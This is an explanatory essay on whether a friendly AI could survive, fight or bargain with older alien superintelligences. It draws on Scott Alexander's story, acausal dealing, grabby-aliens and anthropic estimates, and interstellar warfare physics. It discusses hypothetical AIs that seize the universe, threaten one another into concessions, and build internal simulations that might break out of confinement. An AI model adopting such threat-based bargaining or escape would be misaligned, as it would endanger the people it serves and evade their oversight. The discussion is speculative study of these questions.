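# Could a friendly AI survive, or bargain with, older alien superintelligences?

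## What is the worry about older alien superintelligences?

The problem of older alien superintelligences concerns what would happen to an advanced artificial intelligence from Earth if other species had built such systems long before. People who discuss it use decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose). The problem overlaps with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in a galaxy so old and with so many stars. The literature is small and consists mostly of internet forum posts, along with some papers and one short story.

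A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task, such as a system that does better physics than the best physicists and drafts better treaties than the best diplomats. A friendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals match what its makers would want on reflection. If asked to end malaria, for example, it would do so without killing everyone who could catch the disease. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an early book-length treatment of the idea.

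Making an AI intelligent does not make it friendly, so friendliness takes separate work. A chess program gets better at whatever its programmers count as winning, and if they reversed the rule, it would lose games with equal skill. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI would not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. The sceptic who answered him agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, though he found much of the surrounding vocabulary too full of jargon to judge.

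### The argument

Apply this to a universe with other species in it, and a short argument follows.

1. Intelligent life arises more than once, and some of it arose well before humans did.
2. Some of those older species build superintelligences.
3. Most of these superintelligences do not share human values.
4. An older superintelligence has a lead that a younger one can never make up.
5. So a friendly AI from Earth loses when it meets one.

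People who accept the first two premises usually reason that if ordinary chemistry and natural selection produced intelligence here, it would be odd if they had done so only once among billions of stars over billions of years. The premise about values also covers AIs that remain under their makers' control, since an alien AI could serve its makers faithfully and still have no use for humans. The argument is uncomfortable for anyone working on friendly AI because complete success on Earth would not make any of the premises false. If the premises are true, the most a friendly AI could give humanity is a short happy life before an elder arrives.

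The premise about the lead draws heavily on an older dispute. In a 2008 online debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed in particular over how far and how fast a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities. They called a very fast rise "FOOM". If an AI can go from human level to far beyond it in days, a small difference in starting dates could become a huge difference in power.

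The newcomer cannot easily check whether an elder exists, either. Nothing travels faster than light, so an astronomer looking at a star a thousand light years away sees it as it was a thousand years ago. The discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* adds that if AIs expand at nearly the speed of light, the light that would reveal them arrives only shortly before they do. ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI, and the Great Filter is whatever stops most lifeless matter from turning into a visible civilisation.) An AI crossing the whole galaxy, roughly 100,000 light years, at 99.9 per cent of light speed would arrive about 100 years after the first light from its expansion. Few civilisations would happen to be watching the sky during that century, so an empty sky is weak evidence that no fast-moving elder is coming.

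### Three replies

The easiest premise to doubt is that intelligent life is common. Nobody knows how common it is, and humans may be the only intelligent species. This may not require the astronomical luck that a defender of the argument would claim, because early species could prevent later ones from arising. Suppose a hundred galaxies would each produce ten intelligent species, one after another, if nothing interfered. If the first species in each galaxy spreads quickly and prevents the rest, then a hundred species exist instead of a thousand, and every one of them is the first in its galaxy. The same reasoning applies to larger regions where travel between galaxies is easy. But it doesn't settle much, because a species can be first in its own neighbourhood while an older one spreads towards it from somewhere else. The younger species' friendly AI would then meet the older species later.

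Age may also bring less of a technological lead than the argument supposes, though an older AI could still have far more matter and energy. If self-improvement runs into diminishing returns, an AI that is 500,000 years old and one that is 2 million years old might have nearly the same technology. But if both had spread outwards at the same speed for their whole lives, the older one would hold a sphere with 4 times the radius and 64 times the volume. If resources were spread evenly through space, it would have 64 times as much to fight with.

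The remaining reply is that the two AIs might agree terms. To see when they would, it helps to put numbers on what each wants. Utility is a measure of how much an agent values an outcome: an AI that wants territory might give a whole galaxy 100 and half a galaxy 50. Expected utility is the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, summed. (*So You Want to Save the World*, an overview of open problems in AI safety, lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 work on rationality among the cases where somebody made a fuzzy concept exact.)

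Suppose the whole galaxy is worth 100 to each side, and the newcomer has a 1 per cent chance of winning a war for it and gets nothing if it loses. War is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the newcomer, and a guaranteed twentieth of the galaxy is worth 5, so it would settle for the twentieth. The elder expects 0.99 × 100 = 99 from war and only 95 from the deal, so it fights. But if the newcomer could inflict a loss of 10 on the elder even in defeat, the elder would expect only about 89 from war and would settle too.

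Two agents can both recognize a good deal and still fail to reach it. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs each choose whether to spare or attack the other. If both spare, each gets 3 points. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each AI gets more by attacking, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

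One way out is ordinary, causal dealing, in which each side does something the other can observe and answer, such as sending an offer. This is slow over interstellar distances and impossible between agents far enough apart. Acausal dealing needs no contact, because each agent acts on a prediction of the other. If two copies of one program face the dilemma above in sealed rooms, they will choose alike, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. A program that reasons this way spares its copy without exchanging messages, though acausal dealing is harder between strangers.

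### "The Demiurge's Older Brother"

The best-known statement of the bargaining answer is a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), which relies on acausal dealing almost throughout. Alexander first published it about five years earlier on a website that later went down.

The story opens more than two billion years ago in the core of a galaxy, where an alien species has just switched on an AI named 9-tsiak, whose goal is to maximise a quantity called A. Within milliseconds it concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, that any rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable advantage, and that such a rival would regard it as a nuisance. It puts its chance of annihilation at close to 1. Over thousands of years it could build weapons that make whole regions of space useless, or that infect rival systems and minimise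 whatever they value, and then use the threat of them to set conditions for its surrender. Rather than wait, it walls off part of its own mind and simulates there the older superintelligence it most fears.

The simulated elder, Older Brother, listens to the threats and replies that it is scared too. It is by stipulation the oldest superintelligence, but it could not know that when it woke. Only one AI can be first, so it assumed that it wasn't, and it spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender to somebody older. It gives the example of a universe with two star systems a thousand light years apart, whose civilisations have reached about the same stage. An AI wakes in one of them. Either it is the first, or the other system produced an AI in the past thousand years and the news has yet to arrive, in which case it is doomed. The AI in the other system would face the same doubt. So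 each adopts a policy of protecting the other and its values if it turns out to be the stronger, where that is not too inconvenient, and provided that the other would do the same. By Older Brother's reckoning, this replaces each AI's fifty per cent chance of total loss with near-certain survival, in return for giving the other some help.

The policy can take two forms. In one, called a values handshake, both AIs adopt a weighted mix of their goals (in the story, a plain average). In the other, the stronger AI leaves the weaker one alone in its own star system.

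9-tsiak accepts, and Older Brother asks for more. If 9-tsiak wiped out the biological species that was going to build Older Brother, there would be nobody left to protect, so Older Brother wants such species spared too. 9-tsiak answers that nonexistent beings have no leverage. Older Brother then commits that, if it ever exists, it will destroy any AI that has not promised to spare Older Brother's makers in the case where it doesn't exist. 9-tsiak objects that by then Older Brother's makers will already have survived the danger, so carrying out the threat will gain it nothing.

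Older Brother's reply refers to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who can read people will take him to town only if he is going to pay on arrival, when he already has his lift and could walk away. Like the traveller who pays, Older Brother intends to act as though its choices could determine whether it ever came to exist, and it invites 9-tsiak to consider whether to bet otherwise.

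The deal to spare a species rules out all contact with it, because a superintelligence could steer a young civilisation with almost any signal. It bans probes and radio, and requires camouflage over any large engineering works nearby. 9-tsiak agrees, and the simulation shuts itself down.

The last scene takes place on Earth in 2114. A man named Alban asks the Demiurge, a sixty-year-old AI that watches over humanity, what happened to all the aliens. "I DID," it answers, and it adds that it can save people without existing. The most natural reading is that 9-tsiak's simulation represented every superintelligence that might come later, including the Demiurge, and that the bargain kept Earth untouched until humans could build the Demiurge.

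### What the story claims

The dialogue combines claims that could be true or false independently of each other. Alexander's characters state some of them, and others are assumptions that readers identified in the comments under *The Demiurge's Older Brother*.

1. A new superintelligence should be almost sure that it is not the first, however early in the universe's history it wakes.
2. A lead of a few days decides the contest. One reader noticed that this needs the explosive growth of an AI's first phase to matter more than the slower growth that follows, which depends on how many star systems lie within reach.
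3. The weaker AI can destroy enough of what the stronger one values to earn concessions.
4. An AI can simulate an elder it has never met well enough for the simulation's answers to match the elder's.
5. Every superintelligence reasons its way to the same policy on waking, and keeps to it after learning that it is the stronger party.
6. AIs can prove to one another that they have made such commitments.
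7. A certain share is better than a gamble on everything. Another reader observed that this depends on the shape of an AI's utility: one that values every paperclip equally would take a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of them over the certainty of half a universe.
8. Merging values costs each side little, because most value systems are not direct opposites.
9. An AI that does not yet exist can place demands on one that does.
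10. Meeting those demands requires complete silence, which is why humans see no aliens.

Only part of this requires acausal dealing. Two AIs that met in the ordinary way could bargain over weapons and territory without either having simulated anyone. Protecting species that have not yet built an AI does require it, because they have nothing to offer or threaten with when an elder could destroy them.

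Simulating the elder is also the step that AI designers would least want a real system to take. *distant SIs*, a page on AI alignment whose title abbreviates "superintelligences", warns that an AI modelling alien minds might produce a hostile one that breaks out of its confinement, or might mistreat conscious beings that exist only inside the model. 9-tsiak put the chance that its model could feel anything at less than 2 per cent, but the model said this was wrong. Since no known problem urgently requires modelling alien minds, *distant SIs* advises building AIs that do not think about aliens at all, if possible.

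## Do older alien superintelligences exist, and how far ahead could they be?

An AI can safely ignore aliens only if no older alien superintelligence is about to arrive. The most useful evidence on this is that none has arrived so far.

Our galaxy is more than ten billion years old and 100,000 light years across. Machines moving at 1 per cent of light speed would cross it in 10 million years, and machines ten times slower would need 100 million. If a species somewhere in the galaxy had begun to spread 200 million years ago and never stopped, even the slower machines would have reached the Sun by now. Many of the galaxy's stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so there was plenty of time for a species to start that early, but it seems that none has spread across the galaxy.

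The absence of alien visitors on Earth is better evidence than the absence of visible aliens in the sky, since it rules out every fast-expanding older civilisation that started early enough to be here. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Lukas Finnveden (2019) extended this reasoning beyond our galaxy. Assuming probes that travel at 80 per cent of light speed, he counted about 17 million billion Earth-like planets from which a civilisation could have reached the Milky Way by now. If each planet had one chance in 10^15 of producing a civilisation that spreads between galaxies, about 17 should have arrived, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 36 million. If each had one chance in 10^17, we would expect 0.17 arrivals, and the chance of seeing none would be 84 per cent. So expanding civilisations can't be common, but the absence of visitors does little to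 show whether they are merely rare or so rare that we are alone.

### The grabby aliens model

Robin Hanson and three co-authors have tried to infer more from the same evidence in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021). They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. In their model, no grabby civilisation starts inside space that another already controls. The model applies equally to civilisations of organisms and to an AI.

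The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer, so if planets around those stars are habitable, most advanced life should arise in the far future. Hanson and colleagues argue that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, after which no new civilisation can arise in empty space. Any civilisation that looks out and sees empty space must therefore be early.

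The model has three parameters.

**The power, n.** Suppose that evolution must pass through n "hard steps" to get from dead matter to a civilisation, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing all of them by time t then grows as t^n. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. On the few planets that succeed, the hard steps and the time left over tend to be about equally long, so each takes up about 1/(n + 1) of the total window. Earth can support complex life for another 1.1 billion years of a window of about 5.4 billion. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear instead gives n = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues settle on 6 as a cautious middle value for galaxy-sized regions, and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

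**The timescale, k,** sets how common grabby civilisations are. The chance that one has started in a given region by time t is (t/k)^n, if no other has taken the region first. To estimate k, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years, and that our place and time are nothing special. Today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is then close to a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations start. This method works even if humans never leave the solar system, because the date at which they could have left is still informative.

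The evidence on **the speed, s,** is that astronomers see no alien regions. Suppose an elder starts expanding a billion light years away. Its light takes a billion years to reach us. If its frontier moves at half of light speed, it takes two billion, so we could watch it for a billion years before it arrived. At 99 per cent of light speed, we could watch it for only about 10 million years. Under the model, a visible alien region would usually look much larger than the full Moon. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half of light speed.

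With these values, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Early meetings are possible but unusual. In a scenario with n = 12 and expansion at three quarters of light speed, only 1 per cent of grabby civilisations could meet another within 6 million years of starting.

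Hanson and colleagues say their model is probably too simple. It assumes that every civilisation expands at the same speed and never gives up, and that births are spread evenly through space, though they should cluster in galaxies. They also warn that their power law fits worst if humanity is among the first grabby civilisations to arise, the case where a friendly AI would have the fewest older civilisations to worry about.

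### Anthropic estimates

Treating today as a typical starting date is anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist and from where we find ourselves. People disagree about how to do it, and their disagreement affects the answer here more than most facts about planets do.

The two main rules for reasoning from your own existence are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Under SIA, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, so a hypothesis gains support in proportion to how many observers like you it contains. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would have one inhabited planet or a thousand, and all you knew was that you lived on one, SSA would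 leave the odds even, while SIA would make a thousand planets a thousand times more likely than one.

Finnveden applies the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the roughly 10^22 stars in the observable universe. If civilisations arose once per 10^10 stars, there would be a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have come here. If they arise once per 10^20 stars, there are about a hundred, and it isn't very surprising that we haven't met any. If they arise once per 10^30 stars, we are almost certainly alone. Our not having met any therefore rules out only the first case. SIA then favours the second case over the third by ten billion to one, because a large enough universe would contain ten billion times as many civilisations like ours in the second case.

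Finnveden's full calculation implies that civilisations should be about as common as they can be without our having noticed. The median chance that an Earth-like planet produces an intergalactic civilisation is 3.9 × 10^-17. At that rate, we would expect about 0.7 civilisations to have reached us by now. In his simulations of how such civilisations spread, others would, on average, have colonised 95 per cent of the space that probes from Earth could reach before the probes arrived. If we stayed at home, aliens would eventually take 64 per cent of the remaining space, and 36 per cent of it would stay empty. When he varied his assumptions, the share taken by aliens ranged from about 50 to 80 per cent.

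The 95 per cent figure assumes SIA, which Finnveden doesn't endorse, so it isn't his forecast. He prefers anthropic decision theory, which doesn't change the probabilities but weighs each choice by how many copies of you are making it. For someone who wants to do as much good as possible in total, this leads to the same actions as SIA. Such a person could therefore use the 95 per cent figure for planning while believing that we are probably alone.

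A well-known objection to SIA is that if two physical theories fit the data equally well and one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA makes that theory nearly certain before anyone runs an experiment. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for panspermia, the spread of life from one star to another. A universe where panspermia happens might have a billion times more civilisations than one where it doesn't, so we probably live in a universe where it happens. Our galaxy should then have many planets with life, which would put possible elders far closer than Finnveden's and make their absence harder to explain.

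Tristan Cook applied both rules to the same model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. With his middle set of starting assumptions, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 per cent under SIA and 85 per cent under SSA, if SSA's reference class is observers in civilisations that have not become grabby. The SSA figure depends heavily on whether advanced life can arise on planets around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars that can last for trillions of years. If it can, humans are early, which a deadline would explain. Otherwise, humans are roughly on time and there is nothing to explain. In another run, with different starting assumptions under which some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the SSA figure fell to 59 per cent.

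This is a problem for Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly use SSA with that reference class and conclude that aliens are out there. Cook could not reproduce their conclusion and thinks they compare humanity with two different groups. When they estimate the number of hard steps, they treat us as typical of life on planets that last about as long as Earth. But when they argue that we are early, they compare us with life on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. If you compare us with life on all planets in both cases, our existence on a short-lived planet is evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are mostly barren. Either would make us much less early. The criticism seems right to the extent that human earliness is the main evidence for grabby aliens, though someone who accepts SIA can believe in them without that evidence.

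### The case that we are alone

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) find a substantial probability that the observable universe contains no other intelligent life, without drawing any special conclusion from our existence. They criticise the usual way of using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets on which life begins. People tend to enter one best guess for each factor, even though some are uncertain by many powers of ten.

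For example, suppose there are 10^22 stars, and you think the chance of a civilisation per star is equally likely to be 10^-20 or 10^-26. You would expect 100 civilisations in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, for an average of about 50. Despite that average, an empty sky shouldn't baffle you, because you gave an even chance to the case in which the sky is almost certain to be empty.

Cook reports that Sandberg and colleagues' distribution gives a 38 per cent probability that there is currently fewer than one civilisation in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we see nobody. In a popular summary also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg explains that seeing nobody mostly changes our estimates of the factors we know least about, which makes it still more likely that life is rare. In a 2023 comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring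 Civilizations*, Ord wrote that he thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the affectable universe, the part that anything leaving Earth could still influence, though he called the presence of others "quite a plausible possibility". By Cook's figures, the affectable universe is about 4.5 per cent of the observable volume.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of the rates at which life arises, evolves, dies out and advances to a space age. The model gives a probability of contact for each set of rates. If Earth's timeline is typical, that probability is low enough that we should expect silence. But this result concerns detection within some distance, so older superintelligences could exist even if the odds of contact are low.

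If the universe is infinite, which current measurements allow, older superintelligences almost certainly exist somewhere in it. But nobody can say whether any of them is within reach without first choosing an anthropic rule.

### The limit on a head start

We have not met any older alien superintelligences, and this limits how large a head start any that exist could have, however common they are. Deriving this limit does not require an anthropic rule.

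1. An elder starts at distance D from us and expands at speed v, so its frontier needs a time D/v to get here.
2. It started a time T before us. If T were as long as D/v, the frontier would have arrived.
3. It has not arrived, so T is less than D/v.

Suppose Earth's civilization starts expanding now at the same speed. The elder's frontier has covered a distance vT, which leaves a gap of D − vT. The two frontiers close this gap at a combined speed of 2v, so they meet after t = (D − vT)/2v = (D/v − T)/2.

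A realistic value for D comes from a model by S. Jay Olson, described in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology. In the model, expanding civilisations begin at rare, random points in space and time, and the distances to them are of the order of a billion light years. If D is 1 billion light years and v is close to light speed, T must be less than 1 billion years. If T is 500 million years, the frontiers meet after (1,000 − 500)/2 = 250 million years, 250 million light years from Earth. Other head starts at the same distance give very different results.

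| Elder's head start (years) | Time until the frontiers meet (years) | Radius of Earth's region (light years) | Radius of elder's region (light years) | Ratio of volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 450 million | 450 million | 550 million | 1.8 |
| 500 million | 250 million | 250 million | 750 million | 27 |
| 900 million | 50 million | 50 million | 950 million | about 6,900 |

The limit allows enormous leads if the elder started far away. A fast elder from our galaxy could be at most 100,000 years ahead, while one from a billion light years away could be almost a billion years ahead. Whether the extra volume of space would decide a war at the border depends on how well the elder can defend what it holds.

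An early meeting would be unlikely. The frontiers would meet within 1,000 years only if the elder's head start were within 2,000 years of the maximum. If every head start up to a billion years were equally likely, the chance of that would be two in a million. Cook's more detailed model also makes early contact unlikely. In the scenario that best fits both anthropic rules, there are about 7,000 grabby civilisations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and the chance that light from any of them first reaches Earth in the next hundred years is one in twenty million.

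These formulas ignore the expansion of the universe. This hardly matters in the worked case, because space stretches by only a few per cent over the period, but over longer distances it matters a lot, and some elders will never meet us because of it. By Finnveden's figures, probes leaving Earth today at 80 per cent of light speed could never reach galaxies that are now more than about 10 billion light years away, and a civilisation that started 10 billion years from now could reach only 15 per cent of the volume that we can.

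The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses a simpler version of the limit, in which aliens' head start in years shouldn't exceed their distance in light years. For example, aliens that evolved a billion years before us are probably more than a billion light years away. When v is close to light speed, this is the same as T < D/v. Soares's version also covers slower elders, provided we would recognise one if we saw it, because light from an elder with a longer lead would already have reached us. Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. He thinks humanity stands to win or lose a sphere around Earth with a radius of about 250 million light years, the same radius as in the worked case. His reasoning draws heavily on Hanson's ideas, so neither should count as independent support for the other.

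Soares also gives probabilities, which he describes as rough, unstable guesses not based on any model. If humans never built a superintelligence, he would give a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower us, 30 per cent that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and 20 per cent that we keep control of our part of the universe. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, though he says he has little argument for this. If these guesses are right, an older superintelligence is more likely to be serving its makers than to have killed them.

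### Elders that the limit misses

The limit assumes that we would notice an elder that had reached us. If it hides, it could have any head start, and it could be in the solar system. In Alexander's story the elders hide by agreement. Hanson and colleagues exclude hidden elders by definition, so their figures are no evidence against them. They defend the assumption by arguing that, among many competing colonists, the ones that keep spreading and using resources tend to take over, and that colonists so far apart would find it hard to agree on restraint. This is persuasive for a species that splits into rival groups, but less so for one AI that sends out exact copies of itself, since every copy could keep to the same policy. Hidden elders nearby would belong to what Nick Bostrom calls the "cosmic host", whose norms a newcomer might have reason to follow.

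An elder might also be hard to detect even if it isn't trying to hide. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machine industry could spread with a much weaker signature than the grabby model assumes. An infrared survey that Cook cites looked at about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. This is evidence against elders that use nearly all of a galaxy's starlight, but not against those that use much less. The 2026 paper still accepts the grabby model's limit on how densely such civilisations can be packed, and it favours searching for alien objects, for example in photographs of the Moon's surface.

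*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) suggests a stranger reason for silence. Civilisations might settle in orbits where time passes more slowly, such as those close to the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Good orbits there could become scarce, and civilisations that might have to fight over them would be reluctant to reveal themselves. The paper doesn't treat this as its main answer to the Fermi paradox. If it were true, an older superintelligence could be only about 26,000 light years away, but it would have experienced less time during its head start than we would measure from Earth.

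Elders that stay at home are unlikely to exist near us unless almost no civilisations become grabby. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with a power of 6, we should expect even one non-grabby civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if such civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. Anyone who gives humanity a decent chance of spreading through space should doubt that the ratio is that high.

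Slow expansion creates a worse problem, because it allows both a long head start and an early meeting. Suppose an elder started a million light years away, 50 million years ago, and expands at 1 per cent of light speed. Its frontier is now halfway here, and an Earth AI expanding at nearly light speed would run into it in about half a million years. The elder's light takes only a million years to reach us, so we would normally have seen it. It must therefore be inconspicuous as well as slow. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate of expansion speed no longer holds if alien regions look only subtly different from empty space. They suggest testing for such regions by looking for the long circular arcs that their edges should form across the sky.

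Finally, an elder could be simulating us. Cook points out that grabby civilisations would have a practical reason to simulate young ones, to learn what values and behaviour to expect from the others they will meet. (9-tsiak did the reverse and simulated an elder.) Bostrom estimated that the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could run 10^29 human lives per second. Probably fewer than 10^12 humans will have lived before we start to expand, so using 10^-17 of those resources for one second would produce as many simulated people as real ones. If elders run such simulations at all, most people who see what we see are probably inside one. The sky would then show whatever the elder chose to compute, and we could infer nothing about the elder in charge from the limit. But allowing for simulations doesn't settle the anthropic dispute. With Cook's middle assumptions, the chance that we are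 alone in the observable universe remains at or below 0.2 per cent under SIA, and between 85 and 89 per cent under SSA.

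## Would the older superintelligence win a fight?

An older superintelligence might have better technology than a younger one, more matter and energy, or more time to prepare for war. A long head start may not bring all three advantages, and some of them matter little where the two sides meet.

### Better technology

A lead of a few days could decide a contest between two AIs on the same planet, but probably not between AIs in different star systems. Suppose two AIs wake four light years apart, one of them three days before the other. Even if the older AI attacks at once with a weapon that travels at light speed, the younger one has almost four years to improve itself before the weapon arrives. This makes it hard to believe 9-tsiak's assumption, in Alexander's story, that a rival only a few days older would be unbeatable.

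A lead of millions of years would matter a great deal if technology kept improving throughout, but progress may stop. Nick Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when it has close to the greatest control over nature that physics allows. Once both AIs reach that point, the older one no longer has better technology. Jules, a reader of the story on Slate Star Codex, concluded that an AI's starting location should matter far more than its starting time.

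Nobody knows, though, how long it takes to reach maturity or whether maturity covers everything that matters in war. The speed of light and the energy in a kilogram of matter put firm limits on weapons, but nobody has found a similar limit on strategy. Chess programs, for example, still find better ways to play a game whose rules have hardly changed for centuries.

Even if the elder never stopped inventing, its inventions would take a long time to reach its frontier. If the frontier moves away from home at 99 per cent of light speed, a message sent from home one year into the expansion reaches it in year 100. After 750 million years of expansion, the elder's frontier would have received only the first 7.5 million years of research from home. The newcomer's frontier, after 250 million years, would have received the first 2.5 million. Colonies along the way could do their own research, but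 those near the border would be new on both sides.

### More resources

In the case worked out earlier, when the two sides meet, the elder's region has a radius of 750 million light years and the newcomer's 250 million, so the elder has 27 times the volume. Most of that volume is too far from the border to matter for a very long time. The power a side can deliver at the target decides a war, and that power depends on distance and on how tightly the side can focus its beams. *Tactical and Strategic Assessment of the Local Galactic Neighborhood* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the neighbouring galaxy Andromeda, which it credits with 25 times the energy of the Milky Way.

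The two regions first touch at a single point. Forces from farther away arrive later, so this comparison includes only the resources within some distance d of that point. In a region of radius R, those resources occupy a volume of (2π/3)d³(1 − 3d/8R). When d is small compared with both regions' radii, the last factor is close to 1 for both sides, so they have almost equal resources nearby. Within 100 million light years, that factor is 0.95 for the elder and 0.85 for the newcomer, so the elder has only 1.12 times as much.

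Both sides have also had the same amount of time to build near where they meet. Their frontiers moved at the same speed, so each side settled the galaxies 100 million light years behind its frontier about 100 million years before the meeting.

The usual starting point for estimating how much an advantage in numbers matters is a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. Force A then shrinks at the rate bB, and force B at the rate aA. The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so A wins if aA² is larger than bB². Under this rule, known as Lanchester's square law, a force with half the numbers breaks even only if each of its units destroys enemy units four times as fast.

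Applied to the border, the law gives these figures:

| Distance from which forces have arrived (light years) | Elder's resources relative to the newcomer's | Advantage in quality the newcomer needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 100 million | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 250 million | 1.4 | 2 |
| 500 million | 3 | 9 |
| 1,500 million | 27 | 729 |

The full 27 to 1 ratio applies only after forces from the far side of the elder's region have had 1.5 billion years to arrive. Until then, reinforcements that arrive in small groups are less effective than they would be together. If three units fight two of equal quality at the same time, the three win with about 2.2 left (the square root of 9 − 4). If the three arrive one at a time, the two beat each in turn and finish with 1 left. An elder that understood this would wait until it had gathered enough forces, which would give the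 newcomer even more time to fortify.

The square law may be the wrong model, because it assumes that every unit can see and aim at the enemy. If units fire blindly into a region instead, a larger force takes more hits because it offers more targets. Lanchester's law for that case uses the number of units instead of its square, so the newcomer in the last row would need 27 times the quality instead of 729. Both laws also leave out growth during the war. A self-replicating force that lands among unused matter could multiply faster than it takes losses, and then its starting size would make little difference.

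### Attack and defence between galaxies

None of this matters much if a small force can hold off a large one. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. He assumes that a technologically mature civilisation controls each galaxy and can use the energy of all its stars, and that faster-than-light travel is impossible. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender, and would be very unlikely to wipe the defender out.

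The attacker's most frightening weapon is a laser. Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light, could power lasers all over the galaxy, aimed at one target. Millidge puts their combined power at about 10^35 watts. Blowing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10^32 joules, which the beams would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge writes ten microseconds, which doesn't match his other figures.) The target would get no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the attack.

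But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after that delay. But if a habitat changes its speed by just one metre per second, slower than walking pace, then by the time the beam arrives it could be about a thousand times as far from its expected position as Earth is from the Sun. Millidge's defender therefore takes the hydrogen out of its stars and spreads it among billions of habitats, which change course at random.

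*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's physics, objects that laser beams spread out much more than he allows. This is right for the mirrors he describes, which are thousands of kilometres across. A visible beam from a mirror 5,000 kilometres wide would cover a circle about 3 million kilometres in radius on reaching the next galaxy, rather than the few hundred kilometres Millidge wants. That spread would make it harder to hunt for scattered habitats, but at 10^35 watts the beam would still destroy a planet like Earth within minutes.

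An attacker needs relativistic projectiles to hit moving targets. These are lumps of matter that travel at close to the speed of light, steer towards a target and destroy it by impact. They are slower than light, so a defender that sees the launch gets a warning. At 90 per cent of light speed, a projectile from Andromeda takes about 2.78 million years to arrive, and the light from its launch arrives about 280,000 years earlier. The warning falls to about 25,000 years at 99 per cent of light speed and 2,500 years at 99.9 per cent. A defender that notices a projectile only once it is inside the galaxy may still have decades or centuries.

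The defender can deflect the projectile without destroying it. Burning some of the surface with a laser blinds the sensors and pushes the projectile off course, after which it will probably continue through empty space. According to the anonymous review, this takes more energy than it might seem. To make a billion-kilogram projectile miss by 100 kilometres, a defender that acts about an hour before impact must push it sideways at 25 metres per second, which takes around 10^20 joules by the review's estimate. But the attacker needs about 10^26 joules, a million times as much, to get the projectile up to 90 per cent of light speed. Even if the attacker added decoys and random dodging, the defender could waste a great many shots before losing that energy advantage.

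Invasion fleets are worse for the attacker because they have to slow down. A ship that brakes with rockets must carry the fuel across the gap between galaxies, and it points a bright exhaust at the defender for thousands of years. According to the review, a magnetic sail could brake against the thin intergalactic gas without fuel, although the sail would glow too. Millidge thinks an invader's best hope is small self-replicating probes that slip in after a long bombardment. If one settles unnoticed, it can build lasers inside the galaxy, where the delay in aiming is thousands of years instead of millions. The defender must therefore keep watch over its whole galaxy even while it is losing sensors.

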